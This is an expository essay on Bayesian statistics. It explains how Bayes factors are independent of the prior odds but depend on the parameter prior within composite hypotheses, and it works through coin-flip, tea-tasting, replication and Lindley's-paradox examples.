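# Do Bayes Factors Depend on the Prior?

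## What a Bayes factor is, and the two kinds of prior

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted a set of data. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 5 means the data were five times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and a Bayes factor of 1 means the data favour neither. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys developed the method in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. Researchers in fields from genetics to psychology now use it, often as an alternative to the p-value.

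The Bayes factor comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and uses Bayes' theorem to revise beliefs in the light of data. Statisticians call the starting belief a prior, but they use the word for two things: how probable someone thinks each hypothesis is before seeing the data, and, when a hypothesis leaves some quantity open, how the analyst spreads probability over the values that quantity could take. The Bayes factor depends only on the second. Critics object that priors are personal, so two scientists can draw different conclusions from the same experiment. A common reply, that the Bayes factor leaves the prior out and measures only what the data contribute, is therefore right about the first kind of prior but not the second.

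### A coin that lands HHHHHT

Suppose someone flips a coin six times and gets five heads and then a tail. If the coin is fair, this exact sequence has probability (1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. If the coin instead has a 5/6 chance of landing heads, the sequence has probability (5/6)^5 × (1/6), or about 6.7%. Both are simple hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible data set. The ratio of the second probability to the first is the likelihood ratio, about 4.3. This example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, a dialogue on the website Arbital.

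Each flip multiplies the ratio. A head is 5/3 times as probable under the biased coin as under the fair one, and a tail is 1/3 times as probable. After five heads the ratio was 12.9, and the single tail reduced it to 4.3.

Nothing ties the comparison to a coin that lands heads five times in six. Write θ for the coin's probability of heads. The probability of HHHHHT is then θ^5 × (1 − θ), and when the data stay fixed and θ varies, this expression is the likelihood function. Some of its values are:

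| Probability of heads (θ) | Probability of HHHHHT | Ratio to the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.01% | 0.007 |
| 1/4 | 0.07% | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2.26% | 1.4 |
| 3/4 | 5.93% | 3.8 |
| 5/6 | 6.70% | 4.3 |
| 9/10 | 5.90% | 3.8 |

These are probabilities of the flips, not of θ. The 6.7% is the chance of seeing HHHHHT if θ is 5/6, not the chance that θ is 5/6.

"This coin is biased" is another sort of hypothesis. It covers every value of θ except 1/2, and no single row of the table gives the probability of HHHHHT under it. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite. To get one probability out of it they average the likelihood function over θ, using as weights a probability distribution over the values of θ, the parameter prior. The result is the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis. With D for the data and H for the hypothesis:

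P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

A simple hypothesis has only one value of θ, so its marginal likelihood is just the probability of the data. One definition therefore serves for every case:

BF10 = P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)

H0 is usually the null hypothesis (the coin is fair, the drug does nothing) and H1 the alternative. A BF10 above 1 favours H1 and a BF10 below 1 favours H0. Some authors report the inverse, BF01, so a BF01 of 3.7 is a BF10 of 0.27. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), a widely used review, notes that the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio when both hypotheses are simple. It also gives a rough verbal scale, on which values from 1 to 3 are hardly worth mentioning and values from 3 to 20 are "positive" evidence against H0. The coin's Bayes factor of 4.3 is near the bottom of the "positive" range.

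### Why the prior odds drop out

The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0 before anyone has seen the data. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis after the data:

P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / P(D)

P(H0 | D) = P(D | H0) × P(H0) / P(D)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(D), which appears in both. What remains of the data is the fraction already defined as BF10, so:

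P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = BF10 × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

In words, posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. This form of the theorem goes back to a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys, as the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles notes in *Bayes Factors for Those Who Hate Bayes Factors*. The Bayes factor is therefore the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. Multiplying the prior odds by ten also multiplies the posterior odds by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Kass and Raftery conclude that the Bayes factor is the same "regardless of the value of the prior odds".

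In their introductory blog post *Two meanings of priors, part I*, Stefan and Schönbrodt adapt the story of Muriel Bristol, a scientist who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, and the statistician R. A. Fisher, who doubted it. In their version, Bristol claims to be right 80% of the time, Fisher holds that she is guessing, and she gets five cups out of six. As with the coin, we compare the probability of her answers under each claim. It is 0.8^5 × 0.2, or 6.6%, under hers and 1.6% under Fisher's, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.19 in her favour. Before the test, a mildly sceptical onlooker gave her claim a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and her devoted husband gave it 90%, or 9 to 1. Multiplying by 4.19 moves the onlooker to odds of 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%, and the husband to about 38 to 1, or 97%.

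They still disagree, and the husband's odds will always be 13.5 times the onlooker's, since any further data multiply both by the same number. But the Bayes factor of 4.19 is the same for both, because it depends only on the two success rates and the results from the six cups. In this sense, a Bayes factor is independent of the prior. This follows from algebra, so neither Bayesians nor their critics need to dispute it.

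The same algebra shows that a Bayes factor equals the posterior odds on a hypothesis only when the prior odds are exactly 1. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, examined 167 articles and found signs that researchers misunderstand Bayes factors much as they misunderstand p-values. Confusing the Bayes factor with the posterior odds is one of the errors they warn against. As an example, they reanalysed a study that compared how vulnerable US undergraduates and other Western adults are to depression. They obtained a BF10 of 0.27, so the data were 3.7 times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference. A reader who gave the hypothesis of a difference a probability of 50% before seeing the data should now give it 21%, and one who started at 80% should now give it 52%.

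### One word for two things

The calculation that produced the 0.27 also used a prior. "There is a difference between the groups" is a composite hypothesis, because it does not fix how large the difference is, so Tendeiro et al. had to choose a parameter prior. They say they lack the expertise on depression to pick a well-informed one, so they used their software's default, which puts half its probability on differences of at most 0.707 standard deviations in either direction. They also checked how the result changed under other priors. They are right that a Bayes factor should shift everyone's belief by the same factor whatever their prior odds, but that factor still depends on the parameter prior.

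The psychologist Zoltan Dienes notes in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (2016) that the word "prior" has two meanings. It can mean P(H1), how much someone believes the theory before seeing the data, or it can mean the distribution that turns a theory into predictions, without which P(D | H1) has no value. Measuring the strength of evidence requires the distribution but not P(H1), since one has to know what a theory predicts before one can know how far the data support it. To avoid confusion, Dienes calls the distribution a "model" and includes it in the notation for the Bayes factor. For a replication of a psychology experiment, Dienes reports a Bayes factor of 0.69 with the subscript H(0, 0.18). This means that the alternative was a half-normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.18, the size of the effect in the original study. Dienes's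 claim that belief should change by the same amount for everyone holds for everyone who accepts that model of H1.

The prior odds, P(H1)/P(H0), are outside the Bayes factor. The parameter prior, p(θ | H1), is inside the marginal likelihood in the Bayes factor's numerator, so the earlier cancellation does not remove it.

The distinction between the two kinds of prior is harder to see in ordinary talk, partly because they are not wholly separate. Stefan and Schönbrodt say in a footnote that the two meanings can be unified. With a coin, for example, a reader might give 50% to its being fair, 30% to its landing heads three times in four, and 20% to its landing heads one time in four. These are three simple hypotheses with one prior over them. If the reader groups the two unfair possibilities as "biased", the prior odds of "biased" against "fair" are even, and the parameter prior within "biased"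 is 60 to 40 in favour of the coin that leans to heads.

If the reader grows more sceptical about bias in general and moves to 80%, 12% and 8%, the prior odds change but the 60 to 40 split doesn't, so the Bayes factor for "biased" against "fair" stays the same. If the reader instead moves to 50%, 10% and 40%, the prior odds stay even but the split changes, and so does the Bayes factor. The split matters because HHHHHT is 3.8 times as probable under the heads-leaning coin as under the fair one, but only about a twentieth as probable under the tails-leaning coin. Both moves are changes of opinion about the same coin, but only the prior odds cancel, so someone who has learned that "the prior" cancels may not realise that the split still affects the Bayes factor.

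### The claim that the evidence is objective

Writers arguing against p-values have made strong statements of the claim. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it depends on which other results the experimenter might have obtained. If the plan was to flip the coin exactly six times, 14 of the 64 possible sequences are at least as lopsided as HHHHHT, and the p-value is 22%. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin takes at least six flips, which is 1/32 or about 3%, below the conventional 5% threshold for significance. The observed flips and the likelihood function, θ^5 × (1 − θ), are the same under both plans, so every likelihood ratio is too. *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, a 2023 forum post, began as an attempt to refute this and ended by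 confirming it.

Yudkowsky draws that contrast in his 2009 post *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, where he writes that Bayesian likelihoods "really are objective", provided one uses the exact data. The Bayesian character in the Arbital dialogue likewise calls likelihood functions "objective facts about the data". The medical statistician Steven Goodman, whom Yudkowsky credits with the coin example, had made a related case to doctors in *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics* (1999), presenting the Bayes factor as the data-based core of a method that medical researchers distrusted as subjective. Kass and Raftery describe the Bayes factor as "a summary of the evidence provided by the data". They base this on the cancellation, arguing that the data turn any prior opinion into a posterior opinion by the same multiplication, so the multiplier represents the evidence.

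Yudkowsky's claim of objectivity is narrower than it can sound. In the 2009 post, he asks scientists to report likelihood ratios for the popular hypotheses and, above all, to publish the raw data so that anyone can compute the ratio for another hypothesis. In the dialogue, he asks for likelihood functions and says that a paper should never report posterior probabilities. A reader who later becomes interested in a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can find its row in the table. The dialogue also insists that different effect sizes are different hypotheses. On that view, "the coin is biased" is a label for many simple hypotheses, each with its own likelihood, rather than one hypothesis to be scored. The claim is therefore about simple hypotheses, and it is correct for them once everyone has agreed on the formula that links θ to the flips.

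The data alone determine the Bayes factor between two simple hypotheses, and the prior odds cancel for any two hypotheses. These facts don't imply that the data alone determine the Bayes factor for any two hypotheses, because a composite comparison also involves a prior over the parameter values within a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor are the same number in the coin example, which can lead people to assume they are equal in cases where they aren't.

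Scientists also have a practical reason to make the move, because they seldom have one exact value in mind. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that the usual case is a drug that helps a little, by an unknown amount, whereas Yudkowsky's test of the method compared a fair coin with one particular rival, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. The researcher wants a single figure for "the drug works" against "it does not", but the likelihood function is a whole curve. Another commenter explained that one cannot simply take the area under the curve, because the area depends on whether one measures the coin by θ or by the logarithm of θ, and a prior is needed to weight the points on the curve. Kass and Raftery call the parameter priors "necessary" and count that as good because researchers can use them to bring in what is already known about the parameter, and as bad because they are hard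 to set when nothing is known.

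## Why a composite hypothesis needs weights on its parameter values

"The coin is biased" gives HHHHHT no single probability until someone decides how much each possible bias counts.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that the likelihood ratio has no immediate definition for composite hypotheses, so statisticians must choose among several extensions of it. One extension, the generalised likelihood ratio, needs no weights because it represents each hypothesis by its best-fitting parameter value. For HHHHHT, the best-fitting θ under "biased" is 5/6, which gives a ratio of 4.29 against "fair". But statisticians can only find this value after seeing the data. "Biased" includes coins as close to fair as one likes, so its best fit is never worse than the fair coin's, and the ratio can't favour fairness whatever the flips. The Bayes factor avoids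 this problem by averaging the likelihood over all the parameter values, with weights chosen before seeing the data.

### The average and its limits

When H0 is simple, its probability for the data is a constant, and dividing by it can happen inside the average. The Bayes factor is then a weighted average of likelihood ratios:

BF10 = ∫ LR(θ) p(θ | H1) dθ, where LR(θ) = P(D | θ) / P(D | H0)

For HHHHHT against a fair coin, LR(θ) is 64 × θ^5 × (1 − θ). The textbook chapter *Bayesian Model Comparison Using Bayes Factors* describes a way to average the probability of the data over the parameter prior. A computer draws many parameter values at random from the prior, calculates the probability of the data under each, and takes the ordinary mean. Values that the prior favours are drawn more often, so they count for more in the mean.

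The coin is simple enough to do by hand. If every θ from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the marginal likelihood is ∫ θ^5 (1 − θ) dθ = 1/6 − 1/7 = 1/42, or 2.4%, and the Bayes factor is 64/42 = 1.52. Other weights give other answers for the same six flips:

| Parameter prior under "biased" | Probability of HHHHHT | BF10 against "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 5/6 | 6.70% | 4.29 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 4.46% | 2.86 |
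| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2.38% | 1.52 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1.64% | 1.05 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.19 |

Beta(50, 50) is a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1/2, with about 95% of its weight between 0.40 and 0.60. It suits someone who thinks a biased coin would be only slightly biased. Such coins produce HHHHHT with about the same probability as a fair coin, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

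The last row is for someone who thinks that any bias must be towards tails. For this person, the flips are 5.25 times as probable if the coin is fair, which is "positive" evidence for fairness on Kass and Raftery's scale. The first row gives "positive" evidence for bias, even though both people have seen the same flips and agree on the probability of HHHHHT for every value of θ. The middle row treats heads-leaning and tails-leaning coins as equally likely, so its Bayes factor is the average of those for the uniform priors on either side of 1/2, (2.86 + 0.19)/2 = 1.52.

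The weights can only move the Bayes factor within limits, because a weighted average of likelihood ratios always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For HHHHHT the likelihood ratio is 0 at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and peaks at 4.29 when θ is 5/6, so no parameter prior can give a Bayes factor above 4.29 for bias. A prior that allows only tails-leaning coins can't give one above 1, since no such coin makes the sequence more probable than a fair coin does. If two people disagree about the weights but agree that a biased coin would land heads between 55% and 75% of the time, their Bayes factors must both fall between 1.4 and 3.8.

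The weights therefore matter more when the likelihood ratio varies more over the values that people take seriously. When it varies a lot, most of the possible values may predict the data badly and lower the average, which is why a very wide prior ends up favouring a point null.

### A coin with two heads

The composite hypothesis can also be in the denominator. Tendeiro and Kiers (2018), in *Elaborating on Issues with Bayes Factors*, use a coin that is either two-headed, fair or two-tailed. It lands heads on all four tosses, and the question is how strongly this supports "two-headed" against "not two-headed". They credit the example to Lavine and Schervish (1999), who argue in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not* that Bayes factors are flawed as measures of support.

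A two-headed coin gives four heads in four tosses with probability 1, a fair coin with probability 1/16, and a two-tailed coin with probability 0. The hypothesis "not two-headed" covers both the fair coin and the two-tailed coin. If the fair coin has weight w and the two-tailed coin has weight 1 − w, the marginal likelihood of "not two-headed" is w/16, and the Bayes factor for "two-headed" over "not two-headed" is 16/w.

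| Belief before the flips (two-headed, fair, two-tailed) | Fair coin's share of "not two-headed" | Bayes factor for "two-headed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 99% | 16.2 |
| one third each | 50% | 32 |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 4% | 408 |

The Bayes factor can't go below 16, the likelihood ratio of a two-headed coin to a fair one, but it has no upper limit. On the verbal scale that Tendeiro and Kiers use, the three results count as "strong", "very strong" and "extreme" evidence.

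The three people disagree only about the first flip, because that head rules out the two-tailed coin and they had given that coin different weights. The first head has a Bayes factor of 51 for the person in the last row, who gave the two-tailed coin nearly all of the weight within "not two-headed", and about 2 for the person in the first row. After that, only the two-headed and fair coins are left, and each of the last three heads doubles the ratio for everyone.

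The person in the first row still thinks the coin is probably fair. Multiplying their prior odds of 1 to 99 by 16.2 gives a 14% probability that it is two-headed. The other two people end up at 94% and 99.7%.

### "Not H" as a hypothesis

Few people would write down a parameter prior for an everyday question, but the same averaging is there whenever someone asks how probable the evidence would be if a claim were false. A claim can usually be false in several ways. If A1, A2 and so on are those ways, then:

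P(E | not-H) = P(E | A1) P(A1 | not-H) + P(E | A2) P(A2 | not-H) + …

The terms P(A1 | not-H), P(A2 | not-H) and so on are the weights, and they depend on how belief is spread over the alternatives.

The philosopher Lydia McGrew, writing about the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus, argues that one should compare a claimed event with its whole negation, not just with a rival story built to fit the evidence. She uses the moon landing as an uncontroversial example. If nobody had landed on the moon, there would most probably be no footage and no astronaut interviews. A conspiracy that faked them would explain the evidence, but it is only a small part of "nobody landed", so the evidence against "nobody landed" is strong.

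The blog post *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing* replies with a calculation. Suppose a very sceptical person gives the landing a probability of 1%, a faked landing 5%, and "nothing happened" 94%. The evidence has probability 1 if the landing was real, 0.5 if someone faked it, and 0 if nothing happened. A faked landing accounts for about 5% of the probability of "no landing", so the probability of the evidence under "no landing" is about 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the Bayes factor for the landing is almost 40. But the posterior odds are 2.5 to 1 against the landing, because the prior odds were 99 to 1 against it.

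If we leave "nothing happened" out of the comparison, the Bayes factor for a real landing against a faked one is 2, the prior odds are 1 to 5, and the posterior odds are again 2.5 to 1 against. Including "nothing happened" made the Bayes factor 20 times larger and the prior odds 20 times smaller, so it didn't change the posterior odds.

McGrew is right about what "against not-H" means, and her Bayes factor is correct for that comparison. But a reader could multiply the factor of 40 by the wrong odds. Someone who thinks of the question as real against fake, with odds of 1 to 5, would get 8 to 1 in favour of the landing, although these assumptions lead to 2.5 to 1 against it. The Bayes factor and the prior odds have to use the same list of alternatives with the same weights. Tendeiro and Kiers (2019), in *A review of issues about null hypothesis Bayesian testing*, want researchers to emphasise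 posterior probabilities over Bayes factors, and in this example the posterior odds, unlike the Bayes factor, stay the same.

In the moon example one can at least list the alternatives. A doctor weighing three diseases also has to allow for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. When researchers discover a new disease, it moves out of the catch-all and becomes a hypothesis of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describe. The probability of the patient's symptoms given "something else" is an average over diseases that nobody has yet described. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, object that standard Bayesianism assumes the correct hypothesis is already under consideration, and their alternative requires a catch-all. But including one doesn't tell the doctor how probable the symptoms are under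 it, so any Bayes factor against it rests on a guess. Comparing two named diseases requires no such guess, provided each one fixes how probable the symptoms are.

### Combining two studies of one coin

When the hypotheses are simple, one can combine two independent studies by multiplying their Bayes factors. If the Bayes factor depended only on the data, this would work for all hypotheses. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability for forensic work, gives an example in which someone draws a white ball from one of two boxes of known composition, puts it back, shakes the box and draws white again. The first white ball multiplies the odds of one box against the other by 13. The probability of white on the second draw depends only on which box it is, so the second white ball multiplies the odds by 13 again, for a combined factor of 169.

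A coin that lands heads with probability exactly 5/6 behaves the same way. If HHHHHT comes up twice, the Bayes factor favoring this coin over a fair one is 4.29 × 4.29 = 18.4.

When "biased" has a uniform prior, multiplying the Bayes factors for separate runs does not give the Bayes factor for the pooled data. Each run of HHHHHT gives a Bayes factor of 1.52 for "biased" over "fair", and the product for two runs is 2.32. But the twelve flips together contain ten heads and two tails, with a marginal likelihood of ∫ θ^10 (1 − θ)^2 dθ = 1/858 under "biased". The fair coin gives them a probability of 1/4096, so the Bayes factor for the pooled data is 4096/858 = 4.77, more than twice the product.

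The mistake is to use the uniform prior twice. Given a uniform prior, the biases are no longer equally plausible after the first six flips. The weights are now the posterior distribution, which is proportional to θ^5 (1 − θ) and concentrated on coins that lean towards heads. Another HHHHHT is about twice as probable under these weights as under the uniform prior, so the second run has a Bayes factor of 3.13. The correct product is 1.52 × 3.13 = 4.77.

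In general:

BF10(D1, D2) = BF10(D1) × BF10(D2 | D1)

Here BF10(D2 | D1) is the Bayes factor for the second batch, computed with the posterior from the first batch as the parameter prior. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) calls it the partial Bayes factor and extends the formula to any number of batches. Analyzing the data batch by batch gives the same result as analyzing it all at once, a property called coherence.

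The rule applies to single flips too. Under a uniform prior, the first head is exactly as probable as under a fair coin, so its factor is 1. The next four heads have factors of 1.33, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.67, because each head shifts weight towards coins that favour heads. The tail has a factor of 0.29, and the product of all six factors is 1.52. For a coin whose probability of heads is fixed at 5/6, every head has the same factor, because there are no weights to shift.

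The pooled Bayes factor of 4.77 comes from multiplying the two studies' likelihood ratios at each value of θ and then averaging over the parameter prior, while 2.32 comes from averaging each study's likelihood ratios first and then multiplying. The difference is the covariance, under the prior, between the two studies' likelihood ratios. When the studies agree, the same values of θ have high likelihood ratios in both, so the covariance is positive and multiplying the separate Bayes factors understates the evidence. The error grows quickly as agreeing studies accumulate. After ten runs of HHHHHT, multiplying the separate Bayes factors gives about 67, while the pooled data give about 250,000. When the studies conflict, multiplying the separate Bayes factors overstates the evidence.

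Physicists can avoid the problem by combining experiments before averaging over the new theory's parameters. *The Bayes factor surface for searches for new physics* (2024) uses a separate Bayes factor for each value of those parameters. Physicists can multiply the results from different experiments value by value, as with the boxes, and then average if they want one number for the whole theory. The multiplication is exact if the experiments are independent and the analysis of the second starts from the first's results for any background quantities.

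### Original studies and replications

Psychologists meet the same problem whenever someone repeats an experiment. In *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018) discuss two experiments on whether great apes anticipate that a person will act on a false belief. In the first, 30 apes looked at one of two locations, and 20 of them looked first at the one where the person wrongly believed an object to be. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor against chance was 1.15, practically no evidence. In the second experiment, 17 of 22 apes looked there first. With the uniform prior again, the Bayes factor for the second result is 6.9, and multiplying the two Bayes factors gives about 8. With the posterior from the first experiment as the prior, it is 16.4, and the product is 19, the same as the Bayes factor for all 52 looks together.

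So the first experiment more than doubled the weight of the second, although it hardly moved the odds between the hypotheses. It did this by shifting the parameter prior under H1 towards proportions well above one half, which gave H1 a sharper prediction that the second experiment then confirmed.

Ly and colleagues also point out that the replication's contribution can be found without computing the intermediate posterior. It is the Bayes factor for all the data divided by the Bayes factor for the original study. A well-known golf study found that people putted better after hearing that their ball was lucky, with a Bayes factor of 1.82. A larger replication found almost no difference, and the two data sets together give 0.318. The replication therefore contributes 0.318/1.82, or 0.17. Given the original result, the replication's data were almost six times as probable if luck makes no difference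 as if it does. *Investigating mu and alpha oscillations as indicators of intra-individual success* used the same division on brain recordings, to see what its last 6 participants added to its first 13. For one effect the Bayes factor rose from 3.15 to 5.26, a contribution of 1.67.

Multiplying the separate Bayes factors is sometimes right. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, warn that Bayes factors do not generally multiply across independent studies, but they multiply those from 20 replications of a study that looked for a correlation between conscientiousness and persistence. They assume that each replication has its own true effect, drawn separately from a prior adjusted for its sample size. Under that assumption, one study's result doesn't change the prior for the next, so the product is exact. They add that multiplying would be wrong if all 20 replications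 shared a single true effect.

In the coin example, 2.32 is the correct Bayes factor when two different coins, each with a bias drawn separately from the uniform distribution, both land HHHHHT, but not when one coin is flipped twelve times. Whether a replication is more like a second coin or more flips of the first is a scientific question, and the parameter prior has to encode the answer.

*Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2023) describes a method that deliberately multiplies the Bayes factors from separate studies. After each study, it updates the probability of a hypothesis and uses the result as the prior probability for the next study, but it doesn't carry forward what was learned about the parameters. This is reasonable when the studies test one broad theory in ways so different that their parameters have nothing in common.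 Used on two runs of the same coin, it would give 2.32 again.

Even for a single coin, 2.32 has a legitimate use outside Bayesian inference. When the null is simple, a Bayes factor is also an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null that averages at most 1 when the null is true. The product of two independent e-values is still an e-value. Chugg and colleagues therefore distinguish between combining the pieces into some valid measure of the total evidence and combining them into the same number as an analysis of the pooled data. Multiplying e-values does the first but generally not the second.

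### Why coherence needs a prior that matters

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers argues in Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* that coherence requires sensitivity to the parameter prior. Critics often treat this sensitivity as the main weakness of Bayes factors. An invented trial compares chiropractic treatment with a sham in 10 pairs of patients, and the treatment does better in exactly 5. With a uniform prior, BF10 is 0.37, so the data favour "no difference" by 2.71 to 1.

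Suppose the 5 successes came first and the 5 failures second. The successes alone have a BF10 of 5.33. A fresh analysis of the failures, again with a uniform prior, also gives 5.33, because the uniform prior is symmetric. Multiplying the two gives 28 to 1 in favour of a difference between the treatment and the sham, from data that split evenly. A coherent analysis starts the second batch from the posterior of the first, which puts most of its weight on high success rates. Under those weights, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.22%, against 3.13% under the null. The second batch therefore favours "no difference" by 14.4 to 1, which outweighs the 5.33 from the first batch and leaves 2.71 to 1 in favour of "no difference".

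The five failures are the same in both analyses, and only the parameter prior differs. A method that ignored the prior would give 5.33 both times, so its results could not be combined to match the answer for the pooled data. A method that depended only slightly on the prior would also fail. With 10 successes followed by 10 failures, BF10 is 93 for the first batch, so the second must favour the null by about 344 to 1 for the product to equal 0.27, the BF10 for all 20 observations. The required correction grows without limit as the runs get longer.

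This is a good argument against methods that promise to make the prior irrelevant. Wagenmakers goes further and calls the sensitivity "exactly what is needed", which is true of the updating from one batch to the next. But the argument does not help anyone choose the prior for the first batch, because the updating is coherent whatever prior they start with. For example, someone who thinks that any bias must be towards tails, and who sees HHHHHT twice, gets Bayes factors of 0.19 and then 0.56. These multiply to 0.11, the same as the Bayes factor from all twelve flips at once. The uniform prior gives 1.52 and then 3.13, which multiply to 4.77. Both analyses are coherent, but the first favours the fair coin by 9 to 1 and the second favours bias by almost 5 to 1.

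Coherence also requires that the starting prior stay fixed as data come in. Chugg and colleagues point out that priors chosen by a formal rule can break this condition, because some rules depend on the design of the experiment, such as its sample size or stopping plan. Adding a second study changes the design, so the rule may give a different prior for the combined data than for the first study alone. If it does, the Bayes factors for the separate stages no longer multiply to the Bayes factor for the combined data.

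## The width of the prior and the verdict on a point null

Testing whether a drug's average effect on blood pressure is exactly zero requires choosing how far from zero the prior under the alternative should extend. A coin's probability of heads must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the width of any prior on it, but the drug's average effect has no such bounds. The choice of width alone can change a Bayes factor from mild support for an effect to strong support for no effect.

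### A formula for the Bayes factor

Suppose a researcher takes n measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a known standard deviation of 1. H0 is a point null, μ = 0. Under H1, μ has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the prior scale. About 68% of the prior's weight lies within τ of zero, and about 95% within 2τ.

The hypotheses differ only in what they imply about the sample mean, x̄, because the scatter of the measurements around their own mean has the same probability whatever μ is. Under H0, x̄ follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/n, which comes from sampling error. Under H1, x̄ varies both because μ does and because of sampling error, so its variance is τ² + 1/n. The heights of the two curves at the observed x̄ are:

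H1: [2π(τ² + 1/n)]^(−1/2) × exp{−x̄² / [2(τ² + 1/n)]}

H0: [2π/n]^(−1/2) × exp{−n x̄² / 2}

Write z for √n × x̄, the number of standard errors between the observed mean and zero. Dividing the first height by the second gives:

BF10 = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp{(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)}

The exponential factor measures the gain in fit. H1 allows values of μ near the observed mean, which make the data more probable than μ = 0 does, so this factor is never below 1. As τ grows, it approaches exp(z²/2), the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting value, μ = x̄, to μ = 0.

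The factor in front is a penalty that is never above 1. It equals the width of H0's curve divided by the width of H1's. The area under each curve is 1, so a curve ten times as wide is a tenth as high at its centre. A prior that allows for many different results must give each of them a low probability. Cousins (2013) notes in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that this penalty is often called the "Ockham factor", after the principle that favours simpler explanations.

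### From a narrow prior to a wide one

If 50 measurements have a mean of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.14, then z = 2 and the p-value is 4.6%, just under the conventional 5% threshold. The table shows how BF10 changes as the prior widens.

| Prior scale (τ) | Penalty | Gain in fit | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 0.245 | 0.50 | 4.48 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 6.37 | 1.73 |
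| 0.8 | 0.17 | 6.95 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.094 | 7.26 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 7.39 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 7.39 | 0.010 |

At τ = 0 the two hypotheses make the same prediction and BF10 is 1. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula shows that BF10 rises with τ when z² − 1 − nτ² is positive and falls when it is negative. If |z| is greater than 1, BF10 therefore rises until nτ² = z² − 1 and then falls. If |z| is 1 or less, it falls from the start.

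BF10 peaks when the standard deviation that H1 predicts for the sample mean, √(τ² + 1/n), equals the distance of the observed mean from zero, here 0.28. A narrower or wider prior gives the observed mean a lower probability density, because H1 then predicts means that are typically too close to zero or too far from it. No normal prior centred on zero gives a BF10 above 2.24 for these data. As τ increases past the peak, the gain in fit levels off below 7.39 while the penalty factor keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/τ, so BF10 goes to zero.

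### Lindley's paradox and Bartlett's correction

For a given z, the formula depends on the sample size n and the prior scale τ only through the product nτ². Quadrupling the sample size at the same z therefore changes BF10 exactly as doubling τ does. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) considers growth in n and growth in the prior variance separately.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley showed in a 1957 article, *A statistical paradox*, that with a large enough sample a result can be significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%. Robert calculates that for τ = 1, z = 1.96 (a p-value of 5%) and n = 16,818, BF10 is 0.053, so a reader who started with even odds should now be 95% sure of the null. If the null started out ten times as probable as the alternative, 164 measurements are enough to reach 95% at the same z.

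At n = 16,818 the observed mean is only 0.015, and the values of μ that fit it well (the 95% confidence interval) run from 0 to 0.03. A prior with τ = 1 puts about 1.2% of its weight there. At n = 50 and the same z, the interval runs from 0 to 0.55 and holds 21% of the weight. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, explain the conflict this way. As the sample grows and z stays the same, the null predicts the data as well as before, but less of the prior's weight under H1 falls on values that do.

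They also adapt an example from the statistician I. J. Good that needs no prior. A bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back. Getting 120 white in 200 draws, 429 in 780 or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006. The shares of white are 60%, 55% and 51%, but the closest alternative to five white balls is six, which implies a 60% share. The first result favours six over five by a factor of 56, the second is about neutral, and the third favours five by about 10^135. When μ can take any value, there are always alternatives closer to the null, but the closer they are, the less of the prior's weight they carry.

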